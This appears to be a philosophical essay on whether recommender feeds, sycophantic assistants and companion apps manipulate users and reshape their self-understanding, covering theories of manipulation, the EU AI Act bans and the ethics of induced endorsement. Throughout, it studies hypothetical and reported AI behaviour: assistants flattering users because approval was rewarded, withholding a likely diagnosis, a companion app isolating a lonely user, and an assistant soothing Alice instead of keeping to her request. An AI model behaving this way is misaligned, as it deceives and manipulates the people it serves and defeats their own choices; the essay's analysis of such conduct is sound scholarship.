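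They think information technology suits this kind of influence unusually well, because platforms keep detailed records of each person and adjust what they show her as they learn more. One of their examples is a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target ads at them.

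The agreeable assistant fits the definition well, apart from the question of intent. Dana can see that it agrees with her but not that it would have agreed with the opposite view, and it influences her through her wish for an answer. The feed is a harder case. Like most TikTok users, she knows that it responds to what she watches, but she can't easily find out whether a video keeps appearing because it interests her or because it frightens her. Of the two, only fear would clearly be a weakness to exploit.

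The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and what it is for, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Similarly, Owen could know that the company earns money from his time and still trust his friends a little less each week.

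Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation took place. Susser and colleagues accept this and would call it a failed attempt. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This is a fair answer about the car buyer, but it doesn't resolve the case of Zaire, who takes the influence into account and is still moved by it. If her case is realistic, explaining to users how a feed works won't always protect them.

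Susser and colleagues hold that the deepest harm of hidden influence is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for herself how to live. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that this claim needs empirical testing and can't be shown by argument alone. Claims about changed self-understanding need similar testing.

### Influence that damages reasoning

Other philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is difficult to turn into a definition. Taken literally, bypassing reason covers little besides subliminal messages, and none of the five cases would qualify, because Dana and Owen think about what they see and read. If it covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets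 also count as manipulation.

More promising versions focus on damage to reasoning. Jason Hanna defines at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo requires more. The manipulator must intend the person to respond poorly to her reasons, and must use that person's own ability to reason to bring this about.

Renzo's description of reason turned against itself fits the agreeable assistant fairly well. Dana is right to infer that a well-informed adviser's agreement makes ADHD more likely, but the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks. Nobody intended to mislead her, though, so the case meets Hanna's condition more easily than Renzo's.

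It is also unclear which kind of reasons matter. Suppose Dana is more confident in the diagnosis than her evidence justifies, but her confidence stops her calling herself lazy, and she works better as a result. She has responded badly to her reasons for belief, but perhaps quite well to her practical reasons.

### Falling short of an ideal

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone is trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A guilt trip, for example, produces more guilt than the situation deserves. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's account as the most influential and stresses that the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own.

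That feature means honest mistakes don't count as manipulation. If Dana's sister sincerely believes that ADHD explains everything and talks Dana into believing it, she hasn't manipulated Dana, even if she is wrong. The assistant that keeps quiet about ADHD comes closer to manipulation, because it steers Dana's attention away from the explanation it has reason to think most likely.

The agreeable assistant doesn't seem to count as a manipulator on this view, though, because it isn't trying to give Dana a false belief. If she has ADHD, the same behaviour gives her a true one. Similarly, a human flatterer who agrees with everybody doesn't mind causing false beliefs but isn't trying to. Some philosophers would instead judge the belief by an objective standard, under which the assistant could count as a manipulator whenever it makes Dana surer than her evidence allows.

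Noggle's early account also has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which need not create any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 he widened it to cover influence that works by inducing any kind of mistake, including giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement. The wider account would cover pressure that led Owen to cancel dinner with a friend while he believed he ought to go.

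### Not caring whether the reasons show

Klenk's account has two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method will reveal to that person whatever reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". He changed the term to "indifference" in a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" made people imagine someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

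On one account, whether a salesman manipulates a buyer depends only on why he chose his pitch. If he would have used it whether or not it helped the buyer see good reasons to want the car, he manipulated the buyer, even if the buyer has excellent reasons to want it. This account fits trained systems best, because training on approval or viewing time favours outputs for the response they get, regardless of what they show the user about her situation.

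Suppose a developer trained a second assistant purely to persuade people, and good evidence turned out to persuade Dana best. This assistant and the one that argues openly would send her identical messages. It seems odd that only the second would be manipulating her by Klenk's standard, since she learns the same things from both. The distinction makes more sense with a user whom flattery would convince faster, because the second assistant would flatter that user while the first would still argue openly.

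The account is also very broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that designers of well-meant nudges often manipulate people. He suspects that this is often permissible, so calling something manipulation in his sense is not necessarily a criticism.

Even this broad account requires manipulation to have an aim, which limits how far it applies to changes in self-understanding. A feed trained to increase viewing time aims, in a loose sense, to keep Dana watching. If she also comes to believe that she has ADHD, the belief may be a side effect. The feed could then manipulate her into watching without manipulating her into the belief, even if the belief harms her more than the lost evenings do.

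### Four dimensions for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review these debates with AI in mind. They propose four dimensions that a definition could draw on, but don't settle on one definition. They admit that each dimension is hard to apply.

| Dimension | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | A system may never learn to act on it |
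| Intent | The system's behaviour is part of reasoning or planning towards an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to detect this |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her | She could be ignorant of the training, the decision rule or the system's very existence, and it is unclear which matters |
| Harm | She would have been better off without the action | This takes a baseline and a judgement about which changes are bad |

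Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. Zaire is a counterexample to their definition of coercion, because she knows about the influence and doesn't accept it, but nobody has taken away any of her options.

They are less sure whether manipulation must be harmful. Making organ donation opt-out rather than opt-in greatly increases registrations, partly because changing the default takes effort. This may be manipulation that does good, though it arguably harms people by bypassing their judgement. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would avoid this dispute, but then a program that chooses maths exercises to help a student learn would count as manipulative too.

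The next table applies every account to the five cases. It treats each output as if a person had chosen it for the same reason that training favoured it, so that intent alone doesn't decide every case. The reasoning column uses Hanna's version, and the ideals column uses Noggle's 1996 version.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Damaged reasoning | Ideals (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) | Carroll and colleagues' dimensions, apart from intent |
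|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed drifts towards ADHD | Yes, if it works through her fear | Only if the videos mislead her | No | Yes for the watching, no for the belief | Incentive, partly covert, harm unclear |
| Assistant agrees because agreement paid | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Incentive, covert, harmful if a wrong label leads her astray |
| Assistant argues openly from good evidence | No | No | No | No | Possible incentive, not covert |
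| Assistant withholds a likely label | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes | Incentive, covert, harmful if it delays help |
| App tells Owen that only it understands him | Yes, unless he sees through it | Yes | Probably | Yes | Incentive, partly covert, harmful if he drops his friends |

Whether withholding the label counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account is unclear, because it depends on what "exploit" means. The assistant takes advantage of what Dana doesn't know, but does so to spare her, and people will differ over whether that exploits a weakness. On the other accounts, a kind motive doesn't keep it from counting as manipulation, because Dana asked a question and got an answer that someone had designed to leave out the most relevant part.

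Noggle's and Klenk's accounts differ most over sycophantic assistants. Noggle's is designed for liars, who know the truth and lead people away from it, while Klenk's is designed for people who say whatever gets the result they want. Sycophancy is the second kind of fault, so Noggle's account will tend not to count sycophantic assistants as manipulative, though they are the systems that current training methods are most likely to produce by accident.

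### Whether a system can intend anything

No person chose these outputs, yet several of the definitions require intention. One response is to attribute the manipulation to the makers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can derive an intention to manipulate from its designer's. This works if a product manager told the companion app to discourage Owen from leaving, but not if a developer rewarded the system for winning approval, hoping for helpful answers, and got flattery. The paper acknowledges that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts autonomously, and suggests using foreseeable harm instead, as negligence law does.

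The intention requirement is also less strict for people than it first appears. Marcia Baron argues that a person who aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it can manipulate others without realizing it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. If she is manipulating them, then a chatbot's lack of conscious intention doesn't by itself show that it isn't manipulating its users. A defender of the requirement can reply that Joan at least has a mind that could hold an unadmitted motive, or can deny that she manipulates anyone.

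A different response is to accept a learned incentive in place of an intention. Intention matters in a definition partly because it separates manipulation from accident. An untrained system could produce a manipulative message by luck, and nobody would learn much from it. But if a system regularly produces such messages because training rewarded them, they aren't accidental. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly starts from non-accidental influence, so that its account can include recommenders and generative AI.

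Carroll and colleagues discuss ways to define intent precisely. In one, which Henry Ashton adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A feed could show Dana other videos, records whether she keeps watching, predicts that she will, and scores higher when she does. In this limited sense, it may intend her to watch. But it can't observe whether she believes she has ADHD, so it can't intend that belief. An assistant reads what she writes, so it could observe a change in her beliefs. Showing that it foresees the change is much harder, because researchers can't easily tell from a language model's inner workings how it represents the world.

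Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they varied the share of validation-seeking users in a model's training. Their results are good evidence that the reward made the model more agreeable, but weaker evidence that the finished model is pursuing a goal, since a model may go on agreeing with people long after agreement is no longer rewarded.

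Manipulative messages don't always come from an incentive, either. Language models learn from novels and internet posts in which people manipulate one another, and may imitate them. "Nobody understands you like I do" is a familiar line in romantic fiction. If the companion app picked it up there, and nothing in its training rewarded keeping Owen away from his friends, then there is no incentive to substitute for the missing intention, even though the effect on Owen would be the same.

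Some orchids attract male wasps by resembling females. Biologists call this deception, and the resemblance exists because it works, but nobody blames the orchid. A learned incentive seems similar. It can explain why an influence takes the form of manipulation, which is enough to classify the influence and predict that it will recur, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. Some philosophers therefore say that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". The choice of term matters little as long as the makers remain answerable, and Carroll and colleagues emphasize that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers.

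Holding makers responsible only for what they intended would also give them a reason not to look for manipulation. A company that tests its chatbot for manipulation and finds some will probably suffer for it, as Carroll and colleagues point out about recommenders. It is fairer to ask whether the makers took enough care. In 2025, OpenAI traced part of GPT-4o's flattery to users' ratings. A developer who says that nobody could have expected flattery on this scale is therefore much harder to believe now than in 2023.

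### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of influence since 2 February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left both bans unchanged.

| | Manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
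| Method | Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones | Exploiting a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The system materially distorts it by appreciably impairing someone's ability to decide in an informed way | The system materially distorts it |
| Decision | The person makes one that she would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
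| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely |

Both bans cover practices that have distortion as their objective or their effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written while the law was still a draft, interprets the phrase in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. It keeps intent as a criterion so that systems that manipulate only incidentally are left out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

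The wording partly supports both sides, because "purposefully" describes the technique but the distorting effect can be unplanned. A new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent is clearer. A company can break it by releasing a system without adequate safeguards if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Legislators wrote no such test for manipulation, so it is unclear whether a developer who rewarded a system for winning approval, and ended up with one that flatters, used a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

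The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the bans, using practical examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur adds that authorities have to assess each case individually.

#### A changed belief is not yet changed behaviour

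Both bans concern behaviour, so neither applies if Dana comes to believe that she has ADHD but does nothing about it, even though her self-understanding has changed a great deal. She would have to act on the belief, for instance by paying for a private assessment or giving up her degree for good. The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that she would not have made this decision otherwise, which raises the baseline problem again.

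A trial could show that a system changed users' decisions, but not whose. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people book a private assessment after using an assistant that names disorders, against 240 of 1,000 using one that doesn't. If the labels put nobody off booking, they caused about 60 of the 300 bookings, so each of those 300 people has a one in five chance of being someone whose decision the labels changed. That might be enough for a regulator, because the ban on manipulative techniques mentions groups as well as individuals, but a single user would struggle to prove her own case.

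The harm must also be significant. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, refers to important damage to people's physical or psychological health or finances, and it allows for harm that builds up over time. The effect found in *Inform and do no harm*, the Toronto workshop experiment, wouldn't meet this standard, since the students' beliefs changed but their symptoms didn't. Years on the wrong medication probably would. Accumulation matters most for feeds. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that an evening of scrolling may do no more harm than leaving the laundry undone, while the same habit can take up years of a person's life.

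Some of the chatbot delusions clearly involved significant harm, including deaths. In those cases, it is hard to show that the chatbot caused the harm and that it used a manipulative technique.

#### Who counts as vulnerable

The ban on exploiting vulnerability has fewer conditions, but it may not protect Dana. She is an adult, and worrying about one's concentration isn't a disability, though ADHD might be. She could therefore have more protection from an exploitative assistant if she has ADHD than if she has been wrongly labelled with it, although people who are wrongly labelled may have more to complain about.

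Owen's position depends on whether loneliness is a "specific social situation". The recital's examples, extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, suggest something more lasting than a year of loneliness. If Owen were fourteen, his age would make the case much simpler.

The companion app is still the most likely of the five to break the law. It can distort what Owen does by talking him out of seeing friends, and losing them could damage his health. The assistant that argues openly uses no forbidden method. The agreeable assistant would probably break the law only if it contributed to something serious, such as a user stopping her medication. The assistant that withholds the label impairs Dana's ability to make an informed decision, and she may put off seeing a doctor for years. But it is unclear whether failing to book an appointment counts as making a decision.

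The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to extend the list of bans. It noted that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under the two existing bans, and that the worst addictive design already does. Companion apps may too, if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way, though this mostly restates the law. The Commission promised to keep monitoring these products, and most member states saw no need for new bans yet. Rules on enforcing the bans have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for decisions that would clarify the terms.

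For the drifting feed, the EU's Digital Services Act looks more useful. It requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks their algorithms create and to take reasonable measures against them. A regulator using it wouldn't need to find a particular person whose decision the feed had changed. It could ask the platform how the feed affects people like Dana in general, which is much easier to test with experiments.

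## Judging a change that the changed person approves of

Suppose that a year later Dana is glad of what the feed and the assistant did. She believes that she has ADHD, no longer thinks that finishing what she starts is a fair standard for her, and recommends the assistant to friends. Her approval makes it seem presumptuous for anyone else to object, although she is judging the change by standards she acquired through it. A year earlier, she might have described the same outcome as giving up.

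Her case raises a problem about endorsement, which is a person's approval on reflection. Three claims look plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. If someone endorses the result of an influence, the influence was acceptable.
2. A system that changes someone's standards can also produce her endorsement.
3. An influence can't become acceptable just by producing approval of itself.

Anyone who thinks that a system can lead users to approve of the changes it makes in them, and that this approval wouldn't excuse the system, has to give up the idea that a user's approval is enough to make a change acceptable.

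That idea is attractive because Dana knows more about her life than a regulator does, and a rule that ignored her approval would let other people overrule her. But it has odd results in an example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that would once have horrified her. If her satisfaction is enough to justify the change, the assistant did nothing wrong by disregarding her original request.

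Alice is invented, but there is some evidence that influence can lead people to approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Dana was very uncertain about what was wrong with her. If the assistant's label leads her to join an ADHD group, joining may make her surer that the label was a good thing. This is far from showing that software can replace someone's settled values, and the shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured had mostly gone within half an hour. But the second claim only requires that such a change be possible, and people's standards change for so many other reasons that it would be strange if software could never contribute.

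The third claim is easy to overstate. People who learn to read are usually glad they did, partly because reading has changed what they value, and nobody thinks this counts against teaching them. Approval that an influence produces can still be evidence in its favour, though weaker than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all deep changes help people, and that 90% of those helped and 60% of those harmed endorse the result. Someone's endorsement then raises the chance that the change helped her from 50% to 60%, while her refusal to endorse it lowers the chance to 20%. Regret is the better evidence here because a harmful system that was good at changing people's standards would leave few people with regrets.

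The problem has already affected how researchers measure harm. Sharma and colleagues told their rating model not to count a changed moral view as a distortion if the user had reflected on it and felt it authentically represented her values. This is a sensible way to recognise moral learning, but someone whose values a chatbot had thoroughly distorted might also feel that her new view was authentic. The rule may partly explain why the researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgement.

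### The earlier self and the later self

One alternative is to judge the change by what the person wanted before the influence. This protects Alice but not Charlie, another of Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical people, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

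Charlie's original preferences may also be "adaptive", the philosophers' term for preferences that people form because their options are poor. A woman whose employer never promotes women may stop wanting promotion. If an assistant revives her ambition, the fact that she didn't want promotion before is hardly a good reason to call the change a harm.

The earlier self may also be unable to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul compares some major life decisions to choosing whether to become a vampire, since nobody can know what it is like without becoming one. Her main real example is parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people can't anticipate what being a parent will be like, and having a child often reorganises their core preferences around the child. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book,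 notes that Paul considers the problem "doubly serious" because the person doesn't know how she would value the outcome, and the experience may change the preferences she would use to judge it.

Paul answers that someone can rationally choose such an experience to discover who she will become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that, taken alone, this answer leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity, roughly the commitments by which she already understands herself. A man who had a child only to find out how fatherhood would change him would be failing to consider the child. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes another answer, that people can act on "proleptic" reasons, which they don't yet fully grasp. For example, someone who signs up for a music appreciation class already cares a little about classical music and wants to learn why it deserves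 more appreciation.

These answers all concern people who choose to be changed. Dana chose to watch some videos and ask a question, but she had no idea that doing so might change her standards. She did want to understand herself better, so perhaps she sought the diagnosis as the music student seeks music, but it is harder to say that she sought to value finishing things less.

Judging a change by whether the later self approves of it also has a counterexample. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, discusses a pill that would replace a man's desires and attachments and leave him more satisfied overall, without deceiving him about the world or his relationships. By the later self's standard, he should take it even if he would lose his love for his children. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters may accept this, but most people would also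 care about what happens to the children.

Rosa Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in her life and bad from another. This suggests that neither self is simply mistaken. Suppose Owen has lost his friends because of the companion app and now prefers evenings alone with it. If the change went deep enough, those evenings may now be better for him than the dinners he used to enjoy, but the preference is still objectionable from his earlier point of view. This seems right about Owen, but it leaves open what anyone should have done for him.

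The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wants decision theory to cover such choices. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, starts with whether to try Vegemite and whether to adopt a child. Someone who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can still assign probabilities to the possibilities, as she would with any other unknown. His 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* deals with values that change by giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. With only two selves, the calculation is

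value = w × (later self's rating) + (1 − w) × (earlier self's rating)

If the earlier Alice rates her new life at −10 and the later Alice rates it at 6, the total is positive only when w, the weight on the later Alice's rating, is above 0.625. The formula quantifies the disagreement between the two Alices, but somebody still has to choose w. The later Alice would probably choose a high value, so a system that can change her ratings may also be able to change the weight.

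### Knowing how the change came about

Perhaps the later self's approval should count only if she knows how she came to be that way. The later Alice might be furious to learn that her assistant had soothed her because satisfied users earned it a higher score. This test catches much hidden influence, but the man with the pill passes it, since he can know exactly what the pill did and still be glad he took it.

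The test can also fail by leading someone to reject a true belief because its origin is embarrassing. Dana might learn that the ADHD videos began because she left one playing while she cooked, and in disgust reject the idea that she has ADHD, even though she does.

A stricter version is to consider what Dana would approve of if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state, which on one philosopher's account requires omniscience. Someone would have to guess what the ideal Dana would want, and their guess would probably be close to their own views.

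It may be better to judge the change by how it happened than by who approves of it. That would mean asking whether Dana had accurate information and a chance to argue back, and whether she can still change her mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which draws on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed, endorsed and revisable commitment. It warns that an AI system could pursue someone's stated goal while gradually narrowing their ability to revise it.

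A good process can produce a bad result, as when an honest adviser and a careful listener reach the wrong diagnosis. And some good changes don't come from weighing reasons. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit. A child learns to share long before she can assess the case for sharing, so a standard that required reasons at every step would rule out most of her upbringing.

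Kanwal and Tran propose combining several standards. A system may influence someone only if she endorses the course of events at the end, the influence doesn't increase her factual errors or put her wants too much in conflict with her values, and her preferences stay close enough to a baseline. When it's unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open. Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist, would pass the endorsement test but fail the factual-error test, so the combination does better than endorsement alone.

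A change of values that involves no factual error is harder to catch, and there much depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran write the total influence as

J = Σₜ Δₜ

where Δₜ is the distance at time t between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. They cap both J and each Δₜ. They present the cap on Δₜ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far from the baseline someone can ever be, however slowly she gets there. The cap on J also treats lasting changes as worse than brief ones. A helpful shift of 0.2 that lasts fifty weeks adds 10 to the total, while a harmful shift of 0.8 that fades after five weeks adds only 4. Successful therapy could therefore use up more of the allowance than a short spell of manipulation.

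A better baseline would help, and for education the paper suggests comparing the system with a human tutor. It also accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a path that involves addiction or discrimination. But whoever picks the baseline largely decides which changes are acceptable.

### Therapy, schooling and conversion

People have long changed one another's standards on purpose, and the person changed is often grateful. A therapy client usually knows that she wants to change, agrees on an aim and can stop going. She approves the method beforehand, though not yet the standards she will end up with. Alice gave that kind of approval to a healthier diet, but her assistant used the relationship for something else.

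Children don't consent to school in this way. The usual defence of teaching them is that it leaves them with more options, including rejecting what their teachers value. Pupils' gratitude isn't enough to show that a school has done this, since a school that taught reading but allowed only one book might also have grateful pupils.

Religious conversion is the hardest of these cases because the convert's new standards may condemn her whole former life. Someone who joins a church and someone who leaves it can be equally glad, so their gladness can't show which has improved. Outsiders who worry about a religious group tend to ask whether members are free to read its critics, keep their unbelieving friends, and leave. Owen's app does badly on the question about friends. Dana's assistant does better, although the feed had already chosen much of what she had seen about ADHD.

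An assistant might also have to decide which of a user's changes are genuine. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2026) defends advisers that would learn only from their user and help her pursue her own aspirations. Lang accepts that even these advisers would need a built-in theory of how values change, which would come from outside the user. His critic Matthieu Queloz imagines such an adviser disputing what a user really values by pointing out that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies that evidence like this ought to be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives, or her own diary, showed the same pattern.

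This is a fair reply when the evidence is independent. But thirty friends have seen her in many settings, whereas the adviser has only what she told it, some of it in answer to its own suggestions. A long record is also biased towards the old self. If someone had just lost her faith, years of entries would still describe her as a believer.

Developers face a version of this choice when they train AI on people's moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that they could reweight the data if people have legitimately changed their minds, but should use methods that tolerate noise if the answers are unstable. The answers alone may not show which is the case.

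### Lacking the word for it

Lacking a way to understand oneself can be worse than gaining a suspect one. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker described "hermeneutical injustice", in which a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents some people from making sense of an important part of their lives. Milano and Prunkl retell Fricker's best-known case in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*. Carmita Wood suffered what people now call sexual harassment before it had a name, and she could neither explain it to others nor fully understand it herself. She came to understand it after meeting Lin Farley, whose students at Cornell University had been comparing their own experiences of unwanted advances. The term "sexual harassment" came out of such discussions.

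Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, agrees with the philosopher Arlene Lo that denying abused children the concepts they need to understand what is happening to them is an immensely harmful injustice. A system that supplies a missing concept may therefore correct an injustice as well as please its user. A plausible example is a woman with ADHD who has called herself lazy for twenty years, since many people report relief after a diagnosis.

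Wood's case also counts against distrusting people's approval of a change whenever the change itself produced that approval. She couldn't have approved of the concept beforehand, because she didn't have it. Once she had it, she rightly judged her treatment by a standard it had helped give her.

Sometimes the concept exists but the person doesn't apply it to her own experience. Milano and Prunkl's example is Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, who dismisses a sexual assault on a bus until her friends notice a change in her and ask about it. An assistant could do something similar for a person who has nobody to tell.

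But the wrong concept can obscure a person's situation as much as having no concept for it. Suppose Wood had described her job to an assistant trained only on the writing of her time. It might have called her problem "stress" and given her good advice on coping, and she might have been grateful and never looked for anyone like Farley. Queloz similarly fears that personalised advisers will turn political matters into "problems to be handled by self-improvement, therapy, or private prudence". Lang answers that this depends on the user, since a politically minded one could use an adviser to widen her political awareness. That possibility is little help to someone who doesn't yet know that her problem is political.

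Milano and Prunkl argue that algorithmic profiling makes such discoveries harder by isolating people from one another's experience, which they call "epistemic fragmentation". A woman who sees only advertisements for low-paid jobs can't tell whether men see better ones. They cite a study in which researchers, rather than the women affected, discovered that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs when a user's gender was set to female.

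On their account, isolation can interfere at three points. People may never form a concept because they never compare experiences. The companies that run the systems may not adopt concepts that users have formed. And someone may know what discrimination is without realising that it is happening to her.

They concede that the internet has made it easier than ever for marginalised people to find one another, and that isolation can give people room to explore ideas without fear. The autism videos on TikTok are an example of the first point, since viewers compare their lives in the comments. The argument is therefore strongest about what platforms hide, such as how they group users and what other users see. It may apply even better to assistants, because a private chat has no comments section. Two women with the same bad manager could each get a sympathetic reply from an assistant and never learn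 about the other. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because people usually notice they lacked a concept only after someone has supplied it.

### The same words for everyone

People in separate chats can still end up with the same words. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a scientist with a vague idea who asks a language model for ways to express it. One phrasing "clicks", and from then on she understands her idea through that wording. Dana could come to understand a bad week in the same way. If a few models supply the suggestions for millions of people, many of them may settle on similar descriptions of themselves without anyone pushing them to.

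This process differs from Hacking's loops because it concerns new wordings rather than the classification of people, and doesn't require retraining a model. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that it can do harm even if every wording is accurate, because a community with fewer ways of framing things has fewer positions from which to criticise its beliefs. It also hides where the words came from. When Dana tells a friend that she is "highly sensitive", the friend takes this as Dana's own testimony and trusts it accordingly.

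Mistakes are also harder to notice when everyone gets the same advice. Suppose advisers are wrong about a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If 1,000 people with that problem each ask a different friend, and the friends err independently, about 200 get a wrong answer and can meet others who got a better one. If all 1,000 ask a single model that answers everyone alike, there is a 20% chance that all of them get a wrong answer, with nobody among them to disagree. The average number of wrong answers is 200 in both cases. Real models vary their answers with the question and the user, so the difference is smaller in practice.

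The evidence for this worry is strongest for vocabulary. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. They acknowledge that changes in word frequency don't show changes in meaning, and that there is not yet evidence of lasting conceptual change. On self-understanding, Li and colleagues found that self-ratings converged after chats with GPT-4o, but this may only reflect people thinking better of themselves. People can also resist changes to their vocabulary. The use of "delve" in scientific abstracts fell markedly after the word became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT.

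Hermeneutical justice also requires some sameness in how people describe their experiences. The term "sexual harassment" helped women because many of them came to use it for different experiences. But they arrived at the term by comparing those experiences, and they could keep arguing about what it covered. Users who each accept the term "anxious attachment" from the same model share it without having compared their experiences or discussed what it covers.

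### Breaking the loop

In *Machines looping me* (2025), Bogdan-Andrei Lungu worries that machine learning systems build digital doubles of people and reduce complex identities to data profiles. The article, which uses mental health chatbots as its case study, proposes an ethics of "de-looping". Babeș-Bolyai University, where Lungu is a doctoral student, describes this as normative and technical interventions that break recursive cycles. For Dana, it could mean an assistant that forgets "user has ADHD" after a month, or a feed she can reset.

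One objection draws on Kanwal and Tran, who argue that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, because any design makes some choices easier than others. Even after Dana resets her feed, it will still show her some things rather than others. The experiment on X also suggests that interrupting a system does not necessarily undo its effects, since switching the algorithm off had no effect comparable to switching it on.

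A more serious objection is that some loops correct mistakes, as when autistic people challenged how others described them and helped to change the category of autism. An assistant that didn't receive its users' responses would keep using the outdated descriptions that Fellows feared.

De-looping is more convincing when it targets particular feedback connections. For example, developers could stop rewarding an assistant for the approval its own descriptions produce, while still letting users' reasoned objections change how it describes other people later. They would have to distinguish those objections from mere dislike of the answer, which is difficult when a user is hurt by a description and also right to object to it.
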